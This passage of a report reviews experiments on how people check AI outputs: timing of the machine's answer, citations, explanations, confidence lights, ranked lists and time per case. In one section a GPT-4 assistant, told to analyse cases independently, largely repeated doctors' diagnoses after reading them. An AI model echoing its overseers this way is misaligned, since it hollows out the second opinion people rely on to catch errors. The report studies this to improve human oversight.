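The plan misses some errors. If an applicant never mentions a second job, nothing in the documents conflicts with the application and the AI has nothing to flag. In the combined approach, reviewers of a flagged case check only the flags, so they also miss an undisclosed job in that case. In the simulation, a reviewer corrects errors at the same rate however many flags she has already checked that day. A false flag wastes five minutes of her time but never leads her to make a correct payment wrong, although most reviewers in the earlier experiments did make mistakes of that kind.

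States could test the 80% figure before they hire anyone. Their auditors already re-examine a random sample of cases in detail each month. A state could give some of those cases, with AI flags attached, to a few reviewers and count how many of the known errors the reviewers correct.

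## Deciding whether the reviewer judges before or after seeing the machine's answer

The organisation has to decide when the reviewer sees the machine's answer. Many systems show it immediately, but they could instead show it after she has recorded her own judgement, only when she asks for it, or after a delay. For example, a claims handler could find 12,500.00 already filled in as the amount to pay, or she could read the invoice and type the amount herself before the software's figure appears.

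The three alternatives are all forms of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that the reviewer commits to a judgement or does some reasoning before accepting the machine's advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and requirements to name another possible diagnosis before accepting the first.

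### Reasons for each order

Showing the machine's answer first risks anchoring, in which the first figure a person sees biases later judgements towards it. A handler who has just seen the software's figure of 12,500.00 may misread a smudged 1,250.00 as the same amount. If she types 1,250.00 before she sees the software's figure, she will notice the conflict.

But a reviewer who judges first can become anchored to her own answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision, and that they regret reversing it more than keeping it, even when reversing it gives a better result. She may therefore reject more of the machine's good advice as well as more of its bad advice.

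A reviewer who judges first also has to do the whole job on every case. If the insurer bought the software to save the handler from reading invoices, judging first gives up most of that saving. A delay before the machine's answer appears takes less time than judging first when the work is slow, but it adds up when the work is fast. Thirty seconds on each of 1,000 claims comes to more than eight hours, and the handler doesn't have to spend that time thinking about the claim.

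Giving the answer only on request saves time and avoids unwanted advice, which people sometimes resist. A study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, described in a report on the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, gives some support for this approach. AI help didn't improve accuracy on average, but it worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposed showing the AI's advice only when clinicians are unsure. But a reviewer who is confident and wrong won't ask for advice, and the cardiology fellows described earlier were poor judges of when they were right.

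Recording the reviewer's own answer first lets the organisation see how the machine's advice changes it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes for cases where either the reviewer or the machine is right, but not both. A reviewer who was right can keep her answer or give it up, and one who was wrong can adopt the machine's answer or keep her own. The organisation can't tell how much she relies on the machine from cases where the two agree from the start.

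### A heart-sound system that kept getting worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether judging first helps most when the machine is failing and found no such benefit. The benefit had seemed likely because a reviewer who judges first has her own answer to fall back on.

The researchers call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with AI suggestions that the researchers had edited. The suggestions were right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

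Half the participants saw the suggestion before they heard the recording. The others listened to it, gave an answer, saw the suggestion and then answered again. Everyone could replay the recording as often as they liked.

Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Even in the first block, they did worse than the AI, which was 90% accurate with one error. They must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct suggestions in that block, depending on how many participants caught the error.

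Every AI suggestion in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there equals the share of errors caught. Contrary to Schlicker and colleagues' prediction, participants who saw the AI's suggestion first caught more errors (65%) than those who judged first (52%).

The people who judged first answered before seeing each AI suggestion, and the accuracy of these unaided answers showed no clear change across the four blocks. In the last block, they had more right answers before seeing the suggestions than after, because every switch to the AI's answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Yet their confidence in their unaided answers fell as the AI got worse.

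Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. This could also explain why judging first did not help. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so its answer differed from a participant's whenever she was right and matched whenever she was wrong. A participant who trusted the system would have concluded that her hearing was unreliable.

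Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%), three from each group, volunteered that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said its reliability had dropped.

The experiment is stronger evidence that judging first didn't protect people than that it made them worse. The two groups' accuracy changed differently across the blocks (p = 0.037), but they did about equally well over all 40 sounds (p = 0.716). The gap in the last block was 12.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 points, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

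The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so they can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the AI's errors. The steady unaided accuracy suggests that neither tiredness nor the mismatch did much harm by itself, at least among those who judged first. A real system would rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, though, and a doctor would normally know more about the patient than age group, sex and where on the chest the sound was recorded.

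### When forcing people to think did help

Schlicker and colleagues had good reason for their prediction, because Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had found in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected.

The 199 participants were online workers who looked at photos of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change that choice after seeing the suggestion.

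| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three forcing designs gave similar results, so the table combines them. When the AI was wrong, they raised accuracy from 8% to 27%, still far below what people achieved on the same meals without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed.

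The overall figures imply that forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, people picked the right ingredient for about 72% of the meals with correct suggestions when they saw the AI's answer immediately, and about 67% with forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that the forcing designs made people rely less on correct predictions. At these rates, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right, so it reduces total errors only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

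People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to benefit more. When the AI was wrong, only they got better at the complete task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement. But people who scored low on this trait improved almost as much at finding the ingredient (from 9% to 26%, compared with 8% to 29% for high scorers), so the difference may be smaller than it appears from the complete task.

The participants also found the forcing designs more complex. When the machine's suggestion was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that chooses a design by surveying its reviewers' preferences could easily choose the worse one.

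Forcing has failed elsewhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric assessments of violence risk. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing may have worsened automation bias.

### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

Fogliato and colleagues tested both orders with professionals doing a familiar task. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's findings with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's and could revise their answers.

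The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and they revised about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. They hardly used the advice, whereas the participants in the heart-sound experiment gave up too many right answers.

Seeing the AI first made the radiologists follow it slightly more often, whether or not it was right. For the findings on which radiologists normally disagree least, the results were:

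| | AI shown first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 62% | 66% |
| Wrongful change rate | 4% | 6% |

When reviewers judged first, they caught 4 more of every 100 AI errors but spoiled 2 more of every 100 correct outputs. Because the AI was right on 94% of findings, this means about 24 more errors caught and 188 more correct outputs spoiled per 10,000 findings. Judging first is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about eight times as much harm as a spoiled output. If the two were equally harmful, the AI would have to be wrong at least a third of the time to justify it.

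These calculations are rough because the study was too small to measure such differences precisely, and the gap in catch rates could easily be chance. The gap is at least in the same direction as in the meal experiment.

The order may matter less where the stakes are high. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, the radiologists agreed with it in 76% of their answers if they saw the AI's result first and 65% if they judged first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists may have examined critical findings more carefully in either order. They also knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers, so they may have taken less care than usual with the rest.

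Judging first did not take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. When radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI's answer first said they would ask a colleague 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who judged first. This suggests that those who saw the AI first gave the disagreement more thought.

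### An AI that copied the clinician

The order can affect the machine as well as the person. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. In one group, the AI gave its analysis first. In the other, doctors wrote their own answers and pasted them into the AI along with the case. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, then compare its conclusions with theirs.

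Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% for answers they wrote without AI. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but doctors scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and the next steps when the AI went first. Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with the doctor first. That difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions.

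Part of the explanation may be that the AI's second opinion was often not independent. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first, and 48% of the time when it had already read the doctor's answers, even though its instructions told it to disregard them.

A second opinion can't correct the first if it only repeats it. In principle, there is a simple way to prevent this: the software can analyse the case before the reviewer enters anything, store the result and reveal it after she answers.

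Doctors who judged first still benefited from the AI. After they saw its answer, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues did not report results separately for cases where the AI was wrong, so the trial can't show which order catches more errors. They describe the trial as exploratory.

### Why the results differ

The accuracy of the advice explains a good deal. Suppose a reviewer makes a yes-or-no decision before seeing the machine's answer. If her unaided accuracy is a, the machine error rate is q and the two make their errors independently, she is right in this share of their disagreements:

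qa / [qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)]

A reviewer who is right 80% of the time and a machine that is wrong 5% of the time will disagree on 230 of every 1,000 cases. The reviewer is right in 40 of them (17%). If the machine is wrong 40% of the time, they disagree on 440 cases and the reviewer is right in 320 (73%).

If the reviewer can't tell which disagreements she is right about, making her keep her own answers more often reduces total errors only when she is right in more than half of them. This happens when the machine makes more mistakes than she does (q > 1 − a). The same condition applies even if the same cases are hard for both.

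In three of the four experiments, the machine was the more accurate of the two:

| | Machine alone | People alone | Machine first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 75% | 42% | 56% | 57% (all forcing designs) |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 94% | about 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | 87% | 75% | 85% | 82% |

The columns can be compared within a row but not between rows, and the 90% for radiologists alone is an estimate based on how little they revised. An order that makes people hold on to their own answers could hardly have improved these totals. It could still help them catch more of the machine's errors, as it did in the first experiment and perhaps in the second.

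In the last block of the heart-sound task, sticking to one's own answer was always right, yet people who had recorded an answer first abandoned it too often. Accuracy can't explain this, and confidence is a more likely reason. The veterinary radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and were doing their daily work. Nearly half of the people classifying heart sounds had no professional experience, and on average they rated their own listening skill in the middle of the scale. They also believed the system was 96% accurate.

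How easily reviewers can revise an answer may also matter. The radiologists had to reopen a finished analysis and find the right item among 33. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, participants also judged first, then moved their answers about halfway towards the AI's on average. Someone whose first estimate was 40 would move to about 50 after seeing an AI estimate of 60. Participants moved towards the AI whether this improved their answer or made it worse. Reviewers can compromise like this when they estimate on a scale, but not when they make a yes-or-no decision.

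The experiments also differed in whether reviewers had to answer again after seeing the machine's suggestion. The radiologists' first answers stood unless they changed them. The same was true for the experts who scored teaching videos, and they revised only about a fifth of their ratings. In the heart-sound experiment, participants had to answer again after every suggestion, which gave them an occasion to reconsider. None of the studies varied this requirement deliberately, so we can only guess at its effect.

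An organisation could make the reviewer's first answer binding and send every conflict with the machine to a second person. This would have stopped people from giving up right answers about heart sounds. But it would also have kept Everett's doctors at 75% instead of 82%, unless the second person settled the conflicts well.

### Choosing an order for a given task

A designer should first find out how accurate the reviewers and the machine are when each works alone on the same cases. If the machine is clearly better, and missing one of its errors does about as much harm as spoiling a correct output, showing its answer first is probably better, because judging first adds work and makes people reject more good advice. If the reviewers are about as accurate as the machine, or a missed error does many times more harm than a spoiled output, judging first is more likely to be worth the time.

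The reviewers also need enough skill and confidence to defend a right answer. Telling them that the system is 96% accurate may undermine their confidence, especially if the figure comes from a validation test and has not been checked on current cases. When a handler's answer conflicts with the machine's, she should recheck the invoice before choosing between them. Nobody tested this rule in these experiments, but the invoice is a better basis for her choice than her opinion of the software.

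Fogliato and colleagues suggest still showing the machine's answer first but asking reviewers for a written reason when they disagree with it on a critical finding. Agreeing then takes less effort than disagreeing, so reviewers could catch fewer of the machine's errors. Also asking for a reason in a random share of agreements would make the effort more equal.

A reviewer can judge just part of the task before seeing the machine's answer. If an insurance claim has 20 fields, the handler could enter only the total and the payee before she sees what the software has read. Errors in those two fields cost the most, and typing two fields takes much less time than typing 20.

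Not every case needs the same order. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only on the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A large payment or a low confidence score could trigger it. An organisation can also have reviewers judge first on a random sample of cases, so that it can keep measuring how well they perform without the machine's answer. This may also help reviewers keep their skills. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* recommends that medical trainees reason before they consult AI, but presents this as an idea that still needs testing.

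The sample can also reveal a failing machine when the reviewers don't notice the failure. If the people in the heart-sound experiment were right 75% of the time without help, their first answers would have conflicted with the AI's on 30% of the sounds in the first block and 75% in the last. Anyone who compared the two sets of answers would have seen the change, which only three of the 24 participants mentioned.

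## Choosing what the reviewer is shown

An organisation also has to decide what to show alongside the machine's answer. Claims software could show only the amount it read, such as 12,500.00, or add the part of the invoice the amount came from, a written explanation, other possible amounts or a confidence score. Any of these could help the handler find an error, but could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

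### Evidence the reviewer can check

The software can point to the source of its answer, for example by showing the total on the scanned invoice next to the amount it read. The handler can then compare the two without searching the page.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool of this kind for a court in Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond. In debt cases, this usually means nobody challenges the creditor's papers, so court staff have to check them. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

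The tool checks seven legal requirements against case files that average about 55 pages. It finds the relevant pages, picks out quotes and tables, and discards any that it can't locate in the original documents. A language model then uses the rest to write a recommendation ("satisfied" or "not satisfied") and a short explanation. Reviewers can open each quote on the page it came from.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, either with the tool or without it. Students with the tool were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement and spent 12.8 seconds (about 26%) less on each. The table shows results for five of the seven requirements and the average of all seven.

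| Share of decisions that were correct | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the creditor sued in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
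| Average of all seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |

In the study, the tool was wrong on about 7% of decisions. Nobody planted these errors. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of them but accepted some on cases that students without the tool had judged correctly.

Students using the tool made about one fewer error per 100 decisions than the tool alone, a difference that could be due to chance. If they caught more than half of the tool's errors but the total fell by only one point, they must also have changed roughly 3% or more of its correct answers to wrong ones.

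Every student who had the tool saw its citations, so the study can't show how much the citations contributed to the improvement. Other evidence suggests that they help. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students (Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights direct the reader to the original text instead of replacing it as summaries do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle false statements from AI systems, also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources.

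The tool saved the most time on requirements where students had to search many pages for a specific fact. It saved less time on working out who had owned the debt, which took more reasoning, and that saving could be due to chance. These results are consistent with citations mainly shortening the search.

A citation can still mislead after the tool confirms that the quote exists in the file, because the quote may be the wrong one or another page may contradict it. If the claims software highlights the subtotal, the handler will see that the software read the figure correctly but may not notice that it read the wrong line. Showing the whole invoice with the figure marked is therefore safer than showing only a cropped image.

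Citations also help less when the machine reports that something is missing. A reviewer can check "the last payment was on 4 December" by reading one sentence, but she has to look through the file to check "the file contains no signed declaration". The software could make this easier by listing the pages it searched and marking any it could not read.

### Explanations

Designers have long hoped that if an answer came with an explanation, reviewers would notice bad reasons and reject the answer, but a large clinical experiment gave little support for this.

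In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Clinicians alone were 73.0% accurate. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points when it also showed which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced it. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with the same kind of explanation. The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, and this benefit could have been chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points).

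These explanations were images from an older kind of AI. A language model can explain its answers in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive but no easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues found that explanations alone can make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. In one of the experiments they reviewed, explanations also made people rate the answers as better and ask fewer follow-up questions. In signal detection terms, such an explanation makes the reviewer more reluctant to object (a higher c) without helping her tell right answers from wrong ones (d').

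Worledge and colleagues cite research showing that a language model's explanation doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. A reviewer who finds the explanation sensible has therefore learned little about whether the answer is right.

An explanation is most useful when checking it is easier than redoing the task. Suppose a handler needs 60 seconds to find and read the total on a long invoice. If the software marks the total, she can check it in 5 seconds. If the software instead writes a paragraph about why the amount is plausible, she spends 20 seconds reading it and still needs 60 seconds to check the invoice, so she will be tempted to skip the check.

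Mazes are a good way to test this idea because a route can be hard to find but easy to follow once drawn. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* describes five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How often they accepted the AI's wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money they could earn. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

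The form of the explanation matters too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several forms of language-model output in a study with radiologists. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press report on the study, radiologists were most accurate when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions when it gave a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the findings), even though doctors routinely use such lists. One possible reason is that each reasoning step is a claim that a radiologist can check against the image, while a list can include plausible conditions without any indication of what would rule them out.

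People may also use explanations to find grounds for disagreement. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) describes a field experiment in which people screened proposed innovations with AI help. Mouse-tracking data showed that screeners who engaged more with the AI's recommendations to fail a proposal on objective criteria also overrode them more often, especially when the AI gave a written rationale. Lane interprets this as closer scrutiny, but the overrides may have been wrong, and screeners who already disagreed may have spent longer looking for a reason to override.

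### Arguments for and against several answers

The machine can present arguments for and against several answers instead of supporting only one. Researchers call this evaluative AI. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested it on a legal task that ordinary people do online.

EU law requires platforms to let users report illegal content and explain why it is illegal. Researchers built an imitation social media site and analysed how 450 people in Germany used it. Each person saw 12 posts, two of which were illegal, and had to choose the provision of German criminal law that each illegal post broke. One group worked without AI. A second saw one suggested provision, already highlighted, with a short rationale. The third saw arguments for and against the possible provisions, with none selected.

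In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, it favoured the same incorrect provision in both groups. The third group's display was therefore also biased towards that provision, with stronger arguments for it than for the competing ones.

| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
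| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, people were 28 percentage points more accurate if they saw arguments on both sides. This result compares two ways of presenting AI advice, so it doesn't measure how much better people did than they would have without AI.

When the AI was right, the same design lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, although this could be due to chance. If the drop is real, the design reduces total errors only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time (4.7 / 32.7). Reviewers using the design caught 74% of the AI's errors but wrongly changed 18% of its correct answers, so review improves on the AI alone only if the AI is wrong more than about 20% of the time. For the single suggestion, that threshold is about 22%.

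The benefit also depended on the kind of error. It was largest for near misses, such as suggesting the provision on incitement for a post that broke the one on hate speech. Reviewers are most likely to accept plausible errors like these. The benefit was much smaller for irrelevant suggestions, which people could often reject without help.

Choosing the right provision didn't make people better at explaining their choice. Two trained raters scored the written reasons and found no reliable difference between the three groups. Choosing the right provision also didn't make people more restrained. When the AI suggested a provision that was too broad, 91.7% of those who saw both sides asked for a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance.

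The researchers excluded people who reported harmless posts, so the results provide little evidence about reviewers who object too readily. The two designs also differed in several ways. Only one highlighted an answer in advance, so removing the highlight alone might have produced some of the benefit.

An insurer could use the idea for claims where the software finds conflicting evidence. The screen might show that 12,500.00 matches the characters in the scan but the individual repairs add up to 1,250.00, so the handler has something specific to check. For the many claims where nothing conflicts, a second set of arguments would mostly give her more to read.

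### Confidence signals

A confidence signal shows the reviewer how likely the machine is to be right. It can apply to the system in general, such as "96% accurate in testing", or to the current case, such as a red or green light.

General warnings have done little. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. Displaying the word "Verify" didn't help students in Skitka's flight simulator either. Specific information looks more promising. In another study in their review, people detected more errors in three tasks when they read descriptions of where the AI tended to fail. A note that the software often misplaces decimal points on faint scans would probably help a claims handler more than a reminder that it isn't perfect.

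Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a general signal and a case-specific one together in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard test), along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

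Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, the difference on those cases was about 15 points. But the signals may also have encouraged doctors to use the correct recommendations, and an average over all six cases can't separate the two effects. The same doctors saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't show which of the two raised the scores.

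The benchmark figure was a poor guide to the trial because it described ChatGPT's performance on a standard test, while half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong. Such a figure can also mislead a real reviewer when her cases differ from the test, so an accuracy figure should come from recent cases like the ones she is checking.

A traffic light can do harm when it is wrong. The reviewer may put in less effort when a wrong answer gets a green light, which is when she most needs to look closely, and she may change a correct answer because it got a red one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement.

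Suppose a handler catches 50% of errors without a signal. With one, she catches 80% of the errors under a red light and 20% of those under a green light. If the light is red for a share x of the errors, her catch rate is

0.8x + 0.2(1 − x)

| Share of errors with a red light | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 74% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% |

In this hypothetical case, the signal helps only if it turns red for more than half of the errors. A signal can fall short of that and still have high overall accuracy. If 5% of claims are wrong, a signal that is always green is right 95% of the time, but it would lower the reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 20%.

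False red lights also cause errors. If the light is red for 10% of the 950 correct claims, and the handler wrongly changes 20% of those and 2% of the rest, she makes about 36 errors. If she would wrongly change 2% of all correct claims without a signal, she would make 19, so the false red lights add about 17.

Asking three other models for a rating works only if they don't make the same mistakes as the first one. Yorke's eight configurations sometimes agreed on an answer that differed from the human coders' answer, but they all used the same model. Three models from different families should do better, although they may still share errors if they learned from similar text or can't read the same blurred scan. Before showing a signal to reviewers, an organisation should test it on cases with known answers and count how many of the machine's errors the signal marks as correct.

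### Ranked lists of candidates

Face searches, like the fingerprint searches described earlier, give the reviewer a list of possible matches, usually with the most similar first. Wrong candidates are hard to reject because the software selects faces that look like the one being searched.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. Participants compared a photo with a list of candidates that the software had selected from a large database of passport photos. They made errors more than 50% of the time with adult faces and more than 60% of the time with children's faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by about 20 percentage points.

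These errors greatly reduce the number of matches the whole system finds. If the software puts the right person on the list 95% of the time, but the reviewer recognises only half of them, the organisation finds fewer than 48% of the matches, even though the software would score 95% if tested alone. The results also suggest that daily practice isn't enough to make someone good at this task. An organisation may gain more from selecting and training specialists than from buying slightly better software.

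The order of the list also influences reviewers. For *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror, Wertheim and colleagues inserted 3,680 lists into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied the position of the matching print. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. False matches were more likely near the top of the list, and they happened even when the correct print was further down.

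Each list had 15 candidates on average, and this matters because every extra candidate is another chance to make a false match. In the 2022 fingerprint study described earlier, examiners declared a false match on 0.2% of the pairs from different fingers. If the same rate applied independently to 15 wrong candidates, the chance of at least one false match would be

1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 ≈ 3%

This figure is rough because examiners differ widely and people may judge a list differently from separate pairs. But a designer can't judge a search by its error rate per comparison, because the rate that matters to a suspect is the rate per search.

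Later work on faces helps explain how a machine's verdict influences people. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were after telling some of them that a computer or another person had already judged the pair. The earlier verdict shifted their ratings, and with them the signal detection threshold (c), but didn't change their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones (d'). The shift was about the same whether the verdict supposedly came from a computer or a person.

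A designer could hide the ranks and similarity scores, shuffle the candidates and ask reviewers to judge each one before revealing the software's order. This would remove the cue that the first candidate is the most likely match, but that cue is often right, so reviewers would take longer to find the true match. A shorter list would save time and make a false match less likely, but would leave out some true matches. Rejecting every candidate should be as easy as choosing one, because the right person may not be on the list.

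### Saying that the answer came from AI

Reviewers can respond differently to the same wrong answer depending on who they think gave it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's work and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to either a colleague or an AI system. The mark was always wrong, since some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and the others saw work that deserved a 2.

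The correct mark was easy to find because a list showed which of the student's five answers were right. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the correct one.

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.59 points if they thought it came from AI. The researchers' regression estimate of the difference is 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error under the colleague label. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no statistically detectable difference.

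The label had a small effect compared with the teachers' general failure to correct the mark fully. The harsh suggestion was 3 points too low, and teachers removed only about 54% of that error when they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 47% when they thought it came from AI. Relabelling the suggestion would therefore leave most of the problem in place. Hiding the suggestion until the teacher has entered a mark might help more, although this experiment didn't test that.

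The teachers deferred to harsh AI marks even though they distrusted AI. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying that they rated AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and that most didn't want to use it. Younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most, so an organisation shouldn't assume that people who are comfortable with technology will be its best reviewers.

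The reason teachers deferred only to harsh marks is less certain. Goulas and colleagues calculate that teachers' beliefs about the AI's ability and responsibility explain more than half of the effect. Teachers may have seen a strict mark as rigorous and a generous one as a mistake. But they reported these beliefs after they had chosen a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

Each teacher marked only one piece of work, using a checklist that teachers seldom have when marking real work. Teachers who used the system every day might learn to ignore the label, or come to rely on it more. Even so, the difference between harsh and lenient errors is a good reason to measure the catch rate for each separately. An insurer might find that its handlers quickly notice when the software pays a customer too much but don't correct it when it pays too little.

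## Setting time per case, workload and length of session

The reviewer needs time to check the software's answer, however well the software presents it. An organisation sets that time through her targets, and reduces it whenever the queue grows and it doesn't add staff. In radiology, *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* describes an on-call workload that increased fourfold between 2006 and 2020.

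### How many errors a reviewer finds in a given time

Search theory, which analysts developed for the US Navy in the 1940s, offers a simple estimate. If an output contains an error, the chance that a reviewer finds it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/k)

where k is the average time she needs to find it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, applies this formula to people who check AI output. It assumes that the reviewer looks steadily but has no idea where the error is. In every minute, she then has the same chance of finding an error she hasn't found yet.

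If a claims handler needs an average of 5 minutes to find a wrong figure, the formula gives these catch rates:

| Minutes per claim | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 15 | 95% |

The first 5 minutes catch 63% of the errors, and the next 5 catch only another 23%.

She can't find errors she lacks the knowledge to recognise, so the formula is wrong to imply that she would eventually find every error. Ten more minutes with the biology video, for example, probably wouldn't have helped the experts who missed its mistake about DNA replication. If 30% of the errors are like this, her catch rate levels off at 70%. The formula also leaves out correct outputs, which she may spoil if she looks at them long enough to start doubting them.

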